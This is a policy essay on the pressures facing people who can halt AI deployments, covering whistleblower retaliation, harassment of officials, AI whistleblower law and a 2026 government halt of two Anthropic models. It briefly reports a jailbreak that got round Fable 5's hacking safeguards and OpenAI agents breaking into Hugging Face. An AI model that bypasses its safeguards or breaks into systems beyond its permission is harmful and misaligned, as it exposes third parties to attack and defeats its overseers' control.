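Halting a company's best-selling AI model involves similar amounts of money to the fraud cases, but as in the survey cases, the overseer is doing their job and need not tell anyone outside the organisation.

Everyone in the fraud sample had reported something that later came to light as fraud, so most of them were proved right, yet four in five still said that their employer had punished them. Employers can retaliate long before the facts come out. If nobody reverses the punishment once they do, being proved right is worth nothing to the overseer, and s is in effect 0 in the threshold model.

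Dyck and colleagues also found that the prospect of a better reputation did little to bring people forward, except for journalists in large cases, and that money did more. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of what the government recovers, and these rewards brought more frauds to light without increasing frivolous lawsuits. No comparable payment exists for an overseer who prevents harm by correctly halting an AI deployment.

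Fear also keeps many people from reporting. Of every 100 workers in the 2011 survey who had seen wrongdoing, 65 reported it, and about 14 of them said they met retaliation. The other 35 kept quiet, and about 16 of them gave fear of retaliation as the reason. In a later survey of more than 1,000 American workers, described in BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct*, a third said they would not report misconduct for fear of the consequences. A law firm that represents employees in such disputes commissioned that survey, and the question was hypothetical for most respondents, since only 22% had witnessed any misconduct.

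### When losing a job costs less

People may cite fear because it sounds better than indifference, so a stronger test is whether they behave differently when retaliation costs them less. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests this using changes in US state unemployment benefits, which replace part of a worker's lost wages. States occasionally make these benefits much more generous. This makes dismissal, one of the costliest forms of retaliation, less costly for workers without changing the hazards in a factory. If fear of dismissal keeps workers quiet, complaints should rise after benefits do.

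Heese and Pérez-Cavazos counted the safety complaints that workers at individual sites filed with the workplace safety regulator. Complaints rose after the large benefit increases, as did the violations the regulator recorded and the penalties it imposed.

Other explanations are possible. A state might raise benefits when workplaces are becoming more dangerous, or workers with better benefits might be more willing to complain about anything. But Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found the effect mainly in firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by their poor employee relations and weak internal controls and monitoring. Fear of retaliation explains that pattern better than the other explanations do, though badly run firms may also be the first to cut corners on safety.

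The extra violations suggest that at least some of the new complaints were justified. They don't show that the average complaint was as good as before, because inspectors will find more violations if they look at more sites. Similarly, a policy that makes halting safer for the overseer could produce more false halts as well as justified ones.

In the threshold model, higher benefits lower b_F and therefore the halt threshold. But state benefits would hardly influence an AI researcher who owns shares worth millions. Such a person would mostly lose equity, along with the chance of being hired by one of the few other companies that do similar work.

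Career risk only partly explains why people stay silent. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that employees often don't know that a regulator accepts tips, or doubt that it will investigate them. People who expect a report to change nothing have little reason to risk their jobs. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, describe a Microsoft engineer who told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 that an image generator, Copilot Designer, was producing violent pictures. Microsoft allegedly went on marketing it without significant changes.

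### How authority changes the comparison

All of these people had to persuade somebody else to act, while an overseer's order takes effect without anyone else's agreement. Halting is also safer in one respect, because the employer gave the overseer that power and using it is harder to call disloyal. A whistleblower who goes to an outsider often has to disclose confidential information, which gives the employer a ready reason for dismissal.

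In other respects an overseer is more exposed than a whistleblower. A halt costs the company money the same day, whereas a whistleblower's report may have no effect. Whistleblowers can also sometimes stay anonymous, which is seldom possible for an overseer.

Silence is also riskier for an overseer than for an ordinary employee, because a written warning that the overseer ignored is easy to trace. An employee who notices a danger and keeps quiet will rarely be questioned about it. Nearly all of a whistleblower's personal risk therefore comes from speaking up, while an overseer is at risk either way.

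Research on whistleblowers suggests that people are less willing to obstruct an employer when they expect to lose their job for it. That reluctance favours whatever the employer already planned, which in an AI company is usually a release. The research can't show how large the effect is for someone with formal authority, or whether fear of blame for failing to halt a deployment would outweigh it. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and the successive directors of the US government's AI testing centre are closer comparisons, because they held such authority.

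### Leaving OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, refused to sign and expected to give up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. The company dropped the term and released most former employees from the promise.

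OpenAI says it never used the penalty, but a departing employee who read the document could not have known that it never would. Such a threat can keep people quiet without anyone carrying it out, and then researchers have no retaliation to count. Kokotajlo also described pressure on people who stayed. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had a growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

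Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 attracted far more attention. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

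Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he quit, but not because the company retaliated. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had been there for four months and left two months before any of that equity would have vested. He kept his equity in OpenAI. He was also leaving the industry altogether, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so he had less reason to worry about what other AI companies would think. A mid-career safety specialist who hopes to stay in the field has more to lose.

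Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead the company to cut corners later, so he had no particular act to report.

People at Anthropic mostly agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct, and was still in the job when he wrote this. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

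Such replies suggest that expressing alarm harms an Anthropic employee's career less than the whistleblower figures would imply. But Hubinger's statement didn't stop a product, and a company can much more easily tolerate an employee who says it may end the world and then goes back to work than one who delays a launch by a month.

David Robinson's job was closer to the decision to release. He had led the writing of the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He argued that OpenAI's method of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards by its nature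 "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He repeated to NPR that the culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI answered that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

Neither Coxon nor Robinson accused the company of punishing him, and neither had the power to halt anything. Both made their case publicly only when they were leaving, as one would expect if people think objecting from inside does more harm to a career. But people may also resign because they have given up on changing the company, and those who have the same doubts but say nothing go unnoticed.

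Public resignations can push a company's leaders towards caution. If a model does serious harm after 100 million people have seen a warning, the chief executive can hardly say that nobody raised the danger. By resigning, Coxon and Robinson probably made it a little riskier for executives to do nothing, though each gave up whatever influence he had inside his company.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

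OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the time Robinson left. The company told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had cited how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

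In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side in a letter to the company's oversight groups, including the board committee that can halt a release. They wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood at the time. They said Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and understood that senior leaders supported this. They said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's account that the IT department had failed to remove, and had reported it within minutes. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press.

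Outsiders can't settle this dispute. OpenAI has given few details, though it may have good reasons to keep a personnel investigation private. The researchers have an obvious interest in being believed, and a real breach of confidentiality would justify dismissal at most companies.

The facts of a dismissal may matter less to the colleagues who remain than what they believe about it. The letter's main complaint is that if normal conduct last month is grounds for dismissal now, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Employees who don't know the rules will object less forcefully than the rules allow. That could considerably reduce the evidence for a halt, which usually begins with staff telling an auditor or a committee something awkward. The outside auditors whom the White House agreement requires would learn much less from employees who were afraid to talk to them.

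In a similar earlier case, Tech Brew (2026) noted in February that a woman's departure from OpenAI came right after she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI denied a connection, and the timing alone cannot show one. Most such cases will be just as unclear to outsiders, because an employer that does retaliate has a strong reason to give a different explanation.

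Speaking as a group seems safer than speaking alone. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 open letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. A company can't easily fire 394 people for holding an opinion. Most overseers don't have the protection of a group when they sign a halt.

### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. It also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report internally. It was still a bill when Cortese and colleagues described it in August 2025, and the final law covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.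 Robinson would probably have qualified, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon might well not, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a company can do something very dangerous with AI without breaking any law.

SB 53 does not protect contractors, although companies use them to test models. It also protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it does not cover a post on X or an essay in *The Atlantic*.

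European protection covers more people. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reports of breaches of the AI Act, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to such reports. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. But it doesn't cover reports of dangers that involve no breach of EU law, and a researcher dismissed in San Francisco would find it hard to invoke.

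The United States had no equivalent federal protection for AI staff when Cortese and colleagues wrote. They thought Congress was unlikely to act quickly on the AI whistleblower bill that members of both parties had introduced in the House and the Senate. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced. In 2024, former employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked companies to make voluntary commitments instead. Cortese and colleagues object that nobody can enforce those.

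All of these laws protect people who disclose information. A vice-president dismissed for delaying a launch has not necessarily disclosed anything, and American employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason. An overseer covered by SB 53 could get some protection by describing the danger in writing to a superior before ordering the halt. If the report then contributed to their dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. It could still argue that the halt itself showed bad judgement.

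Federal law protects civil servants who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it generally excludes political appointees who make policy. A Commerce Secretary who halts a model lacks this protection, and the president can dismiss them at any time.

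## What online harassment and threats do to named officials

Whistleblower laws protect officials from retaliation by their employers, but not from strangers who post their home addresses online. An overseer whose superiors support them can still receive death threats after a halt, and so can their family and staff. Some officials resign under this pressure, but many carry on, so evidence of abuse alone doesn't show that it changed anyone's decisions.

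### Criticism, harassment and threats

Criticism of a named official deals with what they decided, whether they are competent, or whose interests they serve. Even rude and unfair criticism can be necessary, because an official who can stop a company's product might do so out of ignorance or to favour a competitor.

*Intimidation of State and Local Officeholders* (Ramachandran, Lee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four degrees of abuse: insults, harassment, threats and physical attacks. Insults demean or humiliate. Harassment is persistent, uninvited behaviour that causes distress or fear, such as stalking. Threats communicate an intention to harm the official or someone close to them.

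Some cases are hard to classify as either protest or threat. In July 2026 protesters left body bags outside OpenAI's headquarters, with a banner naming children who had died when an American bomb hit a school in Iran. *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* (Dellinger, 2026) described this as a protest against the company's involvement with the Defense Department, not a threat. An executive arriving for work might still have found it frightening, but the message was about a choice the company had made.

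Criticism can also be personal without being abusive. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), Foundation for Freedom Online accused named AI safety figures of trying to become unelected overseers of the technology. It also complained that the chief executive of METR, the independent evaluator, had advocated open borders, and that investors in AI companies help fund the organisations that assess those companies. The funding objection raises a fair question about independence. The immigration complaint has little to do with whether METR's tests are sound, but it threatens nobody, and people who want a say over AI releases have to tolerate such criticism.

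Volume causes more trouble for these definitions. If 50,000 people each send an official one insult, no sender has been persistent, but to the official it will feel much more like harassment than criticism.

### Health officers who could close businesses

Researchers have the best data on American public health officers, whom many people attacked during the pandemic for halting activities. In 2020, officers in many places could close businesses, limit gatherings or require masks. A business stayed open unless somebody signed an order, just as an AI system already in use keeps running unless somebody halts it.

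*Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Ward, Stone and colleagues) combined a survey of local health departments with news reports about officials who left their posts, or nearly did, between March 2020 and January 2021. Of the 583 departments that answered the survey, 57% reported harassment. Only 24% of departments replied, and the worst affected may have been more eager to answer or too busy to, so the true share could be lower or higher. NACo's *NACCHO releases report highlighting impact of COVID-19 response* gives 51% for all local departments, from the same round of surveys.

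Most of the abuse was less severe than a death threat. A third of the departments reported a general social media backlash against their leaders, and 30% reported hostile messages sent to leaders individually. In 9% of departments a leader had received threats to their own or their family's safety, and in 7% someone had published a leader's personal details (doxxing). *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* cites surveys in which 23% of public health workers reported bullying, threats or harassment, compared with about 40% of those in leadership positions.

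Ward and colleagues identified 222 officials who left about 2,500 state and local departments over the period. Of these, 120 resigned, 58 retired, 20 were fired and 24 left in other ways. Reports of harassment accompanied 36% of the departures. Some of the officials would probably have left anyway, and the researchers didn't compare these figures with turnover in an ordinary year.

Threats were a poor predictor of who left. The news reports described direct threats against 30 officials, of whom 10 left and 20 stayed. The researchers built their list by searching for officials who had left or threatened to leave, so it probably missed officials who received threats and kept working. The true share who stayed is therefore likely higher than two-thirds.

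Officials who left complained at least as much about politicians as about the public. Many said that elected leaders had ignored their expertise or underfunded their departments, and some had become the public face of policies they had no authority to decide. In interviews for *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, former officials described politicisation, exhaustion and a lack of support from county commissioners. An AI overseer could similarly be blamed for a halt that a superior had ordered, without that superior speaking up in their defence.

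*Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States* (Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge, 2026) found the same two sources of pressure in 50 newspaper articles. It counted 28 violent threats, 28 resignations, 11 firings by people in authority and 22 examples of officials holding steady. One man asked a sheriff to supply weapons and a venue for a duel with a health officer, Tamalee St. James Robinson. She resigned, worn down by hate mail, protests outside her office and the workload. The study covered only articles about harassment and its consequences, so its counts don't measure how often harassment leads to a resignation.

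### When the order itself changed

Resignation counts don't show whether the officials' orders stayed in force. The clearest case of an order changing comes from Orange County, California, where the health officer, Nichole Quick, required masks in public places in late May 2020. Speakers at a meeting of the county's elected supervisors displayed a poster of Quick with a Hitler moustache, and the sheriff's department gave her a security detail after what officials judged to be a death threat. Voice of OC (2020), a local news outlet, reported that she missed several supervisors' meetings and press conferences while under protection. She resigned on 8 June with $75,000 in severance.

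Clayton Chau took over on Tuesday and said he would study infection and hospital figures for the next 21 days to see whether it was safe to amend Orange County's mask order. On Thursday he replaced the order with a recommendation. He denied that public pushback was the reason and said he wanted the county's rules to match the state's, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Orange County rescinds coronavirus mask mandate amid pushback, resignation* (2020).

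That explanation is plausible, since Riverside and San Bernardino counties had also dropped their mask requirements. But Chau abandoned a three-week review after two days, and on the day he changed the order the county reported its third-highest number of new infections so far. He also faced pressure unrelated to threats, since supervisors had questioned him sharply on his first day and the sheriff's department had said it would not enforce the order. A week later the state required masks everywhere, which moved the blame to the governor's administration.

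Quick, who had signed the order, defended it until she left, and the county changed it only after replacing her. If threats had any effect in Orange County, they led her to leave rather than to change her mind. She would count as unaffected in a study that measured only whether threatened officials reversed their decisions.

Opponents can also take away officials' authority. The Kansas legislature passed laws that stripped the governor and local health officers of the powers they had used to impose restrictions, so even an official who was indifferent to abuse could have lost the ability to act.

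Harassment of local health departments became less common as the COVID-19 emergency passed. Davis, Perkins and colleagues reported in *When Protecting the Public’s Health Turns into Threats Against Public Health* (2025) that seven in ten local health departments had experienced harassment over COVID-19 between March 2020 and September 2022, but only three in ten reported harassment over any public health measure in 2023. That year, 6% of departments lost or reassigned leaders or staff because of political pressure.

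### What elected officials say they avoid

Health departments kept no record of the orders that officers considered but dropped. Surveys of elected officials come closer to measuring decisions like these, because respondents report what abuse has made them less willing to do.

Ramachandran and colleagues drew on answers from more than 1,700 state and local officeholders across the United States. Among state legislators, 43% had received threats during their current term or the campaign before it. About 20% of state officeholders and 40% of local ones said abuse had made them less willing to work on controversial topics. More than 40% of local officeholders, and about half of the women among them, were less willing to run again or seek higher office.

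About 20% of state legislators admitted to avoiding controversial topics because of abuse, while 53% believed that abuse had deterred their colleagues. The German managers who made defensive decisions also noticed fear more readily in their colleagues than in themselves. If people understate their own fear and overstate other people's, the real figure may lie between 20% and 53%.

The survey also did not check the answers against votes or bills, so officials who said they were "less willing" may not have done less. The headline figures don't show which position the officials were afraid to take. Still, when legislators avoid a subject such as AI, the present law usually stays in place.

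*Leading Under Pressure* (2026), a briefing for mayors by the Mayors Innovation Project, cites a count by Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative in which threats and harassment against local elected officials rose by 14% between 2023 and 2024, to 74% above the 2022 level. Local election officials, who resemble AI overseers more closely because they apply rules to disputed cases under their own names, instead reported a fall. In a Brennan Center survey (2026), 32% had experienced threats, harassment or abuse, down from 38% in the previous year's survey. Of the 14% who had received threats, nearly two-thirds had received them in person, so the threats aren't only online.

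### Missy Cummings and Tesla

Technology regulators face another difficulty, because the head of a company they regulate may have an enormous personal following. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at Duke University, had often criticised Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. In October 2021 NHTSA, the American road safety agency, chose her as senior safety adviser. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that her record was "extremely biased against Tesla". By the next afternoon, according to Transport Topics, a petition against her had almost 10,000 signatures.

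Some of the criticism was fair. Cummings sat on the board of Veoneer, a company that promoted the laser sensors Musk had rejected for Tesla's cars, and a regulator shouldn't rule on a business when she has a financial conflict of interest. Drive Tesla Canada, a site for Tesla enthusiasts, reported in *NHTSA Safety Advisor Dr. Mary “Missy” Cummings ordered to recuse herself* that she had to stay out of matters relating to Tesla. Recusal is an ordinary remedy, and a polite letter could have prompted it.

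An article quoted on the blog Observational Epidemiology (2021) reported that Cummings seemingly deleted her Twitter account after two days of online harassment. *Tesla fan attacks on government's new safety advisor are 'calculated'* (McFarland) reported that Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the separate federal board that investigates crashes, called the backlash a deliberate attempt to shift attention away from safety questions about Tesla's technology. The article quoted on the blog also said that a senior adviser like Cummings has little power to set policy, and predicted that no Autopilot recall would come soon. People therefore attacked Cummings because of what they expected of her, before she had done anything in the job.

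She took the post anyway, held it for about a year and kept calling for tougher regulation after she left. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), she said she was "not anti-Tesla" but against introducing new technologies irresponsibly. In a story carried by MPR News (2025), she said that while studying data at NHTSA she had seen "crash after crash after crash, predominantly Teslas". The agency used those crash reports to help build its case for the Autopilot recall of late 2023, in which Tesla agreed to update the software.

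NHTSA had ordered companies to file the reports before Cummings arrived, and she had left by the time of the recall, so her contribution is hard to judge. But the campaign did not stop the agency. Tesla's supporters drove one well-known adviser off Twitter, while officials few of them had heard of kept collecting evidence.

### Julie Inman Grant and X

Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety commissioner, had no such protection. The law gave her personally the power to order platforms to remove certain illegal content. On 15 April 2024, a 16-year-old boy stabbed a bishop during a service in a Sydney church, and a video of the attack spread online. Inman Grant ordered the platforms to take it down. Meta complied within the hour, but X, which Musk had bought in 2022, left it up.

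After a federal court granted a temporary injunction against X, Musk called Inman Grant an "eSafety Commissar" in a post to his 192 million followers. In *It's Everyone's Problem*, Jankowicz, Gomez-O'Keefe and colleagues (2024) counted 73,694 mentions of her or her office on X on 23 April, compared with a daily average of 145 for most of 2023.

The researchers used one of OpenAI's language models and a list of abusive terms to examine 1,054 of the posts from 22 and 23 April. They classed 83% as negative, which would include ordinary criticism of the official's attempt to remove a video worldwide. The model classed 10% of all the posts as threatening, and more than a tenth of the negative posts contained sexist slurs or stereotypes. People also published personal details of the official's family, and she received death threats credible enough to involve the federal police. Jankowicz wasn't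 a detached observer, because she had resigned in 2022 as head of a US government board on disinformation after a similar campaign against it and her, but the count of mentions doesn't depend on her judgement.

In early June Inman Grant dropped the federal court case. The court had refused in May to extend the injunction, which left her with a weak case, and she said she wanted to consolidate the dispute in a tribunal, where it continued. Her office had five other cases against X at the time. It has since taken on enforcing Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, which took effect in December 2025. Her conduct gives little sign that the abuse made her less willing to act.

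The harassment did make it harder for her to act. Mentions of her still averaged 2,585 a day between May and mid-June, after Musk had stopped posting about her. Campaigners then set out to swamp her office with freedom-of-information requests, which rose by more than 3,000%. Each request was lawful, and the right to make them helps hold officials accountable, but together they took staff away from helping Australian victims of online abuse. An agency that halted a popular AI system could lose weeks of work to lawful requests in the same way.

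Inman Grant and Quick each received death threats over an official order, but Inman Grant had much better prospects of keeping her post. Her powers came from national law, the prime minister publicly supported her, and most of her attackers were not the voters or politicians who controlled her job.

### Threats against people who deploy AI

Almost all of this pressure discouraged intervention. In 2026, opponents of AI began threatening the people building it, which created pressure to intervene. On 10 April, somebody threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that officers found a manifesto calling for the killing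 of AI chief executives and investors.

Five days later, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt, and the police made no arrest. In the same month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin the children of company employees. Police records seen by Ellis and colleagues describe several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, so not all the targets were famous executives.

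In principle such threats could make a halt more attractive. Let d be the personal cost that an overseer expects from threats if a system stays in use, and would escape by halting it. In the threshold model, letting the system run now costs d more, whether or not it is dangerous, so the halt threshold becomes

(B + b_F − d) / (H + B + b_M + s·b_F)

For the overseer who halts at 29%, a d of 20 would lower the threshold to about 18%.

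Threats give an executive a reason to halt a deployment only if halting would end them. The manifesto was directed at AI executives and investors in general, and Altman would still be an AI executive after delaying a product. The man who threatened the children said he was punishing the company for a theft. An executive who expects the same danger whether or not a model is halted has no reason to let it affect the decision. Threats that demanded the withdrawal of one named system would be more likely to lead to a halt, though a company might refuse to give in for fear of inviting more.

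No AI company is known to have delayed or withdrawn a product because of these threats. Anthropic did switch off two models in June 2026, but in response to the Commerce Department's letter. The documented reactions concern security and publicity. Ellis and colleagues reported that executives were reconsidering their security and how they talk about their products. The Italian newspaper Il Post reported in *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were spending millions of dollars on guarding their executives. If executives become less frank about their products' dangers to avoid provoking anyone, outsiders will have less evidence on which to order a halt.

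Protection is also unevenly distributed. Davis and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the health departments that experienced harassment in 2023 received no protection. Local bodies helped 47% of large departments, compared with 15% of small ones. A company can pay to reduce d for the person who launches a model, but an official in a small agency who wants to stop that model may have to rely on the local police, which leaves b_F unchanged.

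### Changed decisions, resignations and people who never apply

There is little direct evidence that harassment changes officials' decisions. In a University of San Diego study of elected officials in Southern California, 6% of those interviewed had changed a vote on a specific issue because of a climate of fear, according to a TribLive commentary by the study's lead author. The true share could be higher, since people may be ashamed to admit this. A councillor casts hundreds of votes, but an AI overseer might face only one or two serious decisions about halting a deployment in a whole term, so even 6% would matter.

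Far more officials consider leaving than leave. In the same study, 43% of survey respondents said that threats and harassment had made them consider it. A resignation affects how the power to halt is used, either through the successor, as in Orange County, or through the vacancy before one arrives. Ward and colleagues note that some states responded to departures by putting several counties under one health official. While an AI overseer's post is empty or its holder is overstretched, the deployment continues by default.

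People who never apply because of threats are the hardest to count. In a national survey by the Mayors Innovation Project, 69% of mayors knew someone who had decided not to run for office because of threats or fear of violence. Several mayors may have had the same person in mind, so this is not the share of potential candidates who decide against running. More than half of the election officials in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey worried that threats, harassment and intimidation would make it harder to keep or recruit election workers.

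The people who remain willing to serve will differ from those who withdraw, but not always in the same way. Women in local office were more likely than others to say that abuse had made them reluctant to continue. But in KGTV's *Study finds local white male conservative officials now target of harassment*, a researcher on the San Diego project said that white, rural and conservative officials were taking threats more seriously than before and considering leaving. Some of those who accept a controversial post anyway will have unusually firm opinions, as Vinay Prasad did at the FDA. Others will be people nobody powerful objects to, and an overseer no AI company objects to is unlikely to be quick to halt a deployment.

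The SAFE AI Act draft would create such posts by putting government evaluators inside AI companies. The Foundation for Freedom Online was already attacking prospective evaluators by name in September 2026, before Congress had created any of the jobs. A qualified researcher might accept that criticism as part of public life but decide to stay at a university after reading what happened to Inman Grant's family, and the government would never know it had lost an applicant.

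## What happened when AI systems were halted

By December 2026 only a few overseers had halted an AI system, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. The table also includes the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, which did not stop any product but is the best-known attempt by an AI company's directors to overrule its chief executive.

| Case | Who decided | Who took the blame | How long it lasted | Why it ended |
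|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | President Trump; Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed | Officials blamed Anthropic, critics blamed the administration | 18 days | Anthropic added a safeguard and made promises to the government |
| Dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023 | Four named directors | The directors | About four days | Most staff threatened to leave |
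| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Dario Amodei, its chief executive | Hardly anyone | At least six weeks planned | Due to end in January |
| Waymo's freeway rides, November 2026 | The state of California | Waymo | At least a week | Had not ended by 18 November |

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking.

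Some officials already distrusted Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon that spring over military use of its models. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked.

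The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

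If officials had done nothing after those calls, and hackers had used Fable 5 to attack a bank, anyone looking for someone to blame would have found the calls. In the threshold model, the calls raised b_M, the blame for a missed halt.

On 12 June Lutnick telephoned Amodei. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that he called at President Trump's direction and told Amodei to expect a letter imposing export controls. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. When Amodei realised this and called back, Lutnick said that taking the models offline was the goal. Users had lost access to both models by about 10 p.m.

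Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, while the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency judged its changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations using Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

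One cabinet secretary signed the order that halted Fable 5 on 12 June, but several agency heads had to approve its return. The order made the model unavailable by default, and any official who approved its return could share the blame for a later attack. Those officials were in much the same position as an FDA reviewer deciding whether to approve a new drug, so fear of blame may have prolonged the halt. Engineering work also took time, and nobody outside the talks can say how many of the 18 days were due to each.

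To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research.

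### Whether the June halt was a false one

Anthropic argued that Amazon's finding revealed no special danger. It tested eight models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the demonstration attack that Fable 5 had produced for Amazon. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at the company's request, reached a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions that people defending a computer system would ask.

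An open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, made the same argument and had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the export controls, complained that some signatories had earlier described Mythos as a threat and were now playing down what it could do.

An administration official told Axios that because other companies' models fell short of Mythos, the government did not regard them as national security threats. Someone who takes this view could worry about any bypass of Fable 5, even one with modest results, because a better one might expose all the underlying hacking ability. Amazon's report did not demonstrate such a bypass, and Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

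Officials also gave more than one reason for the halt. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, objected that the letter never explained which military uses the models made possible. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a source who said that officials had acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

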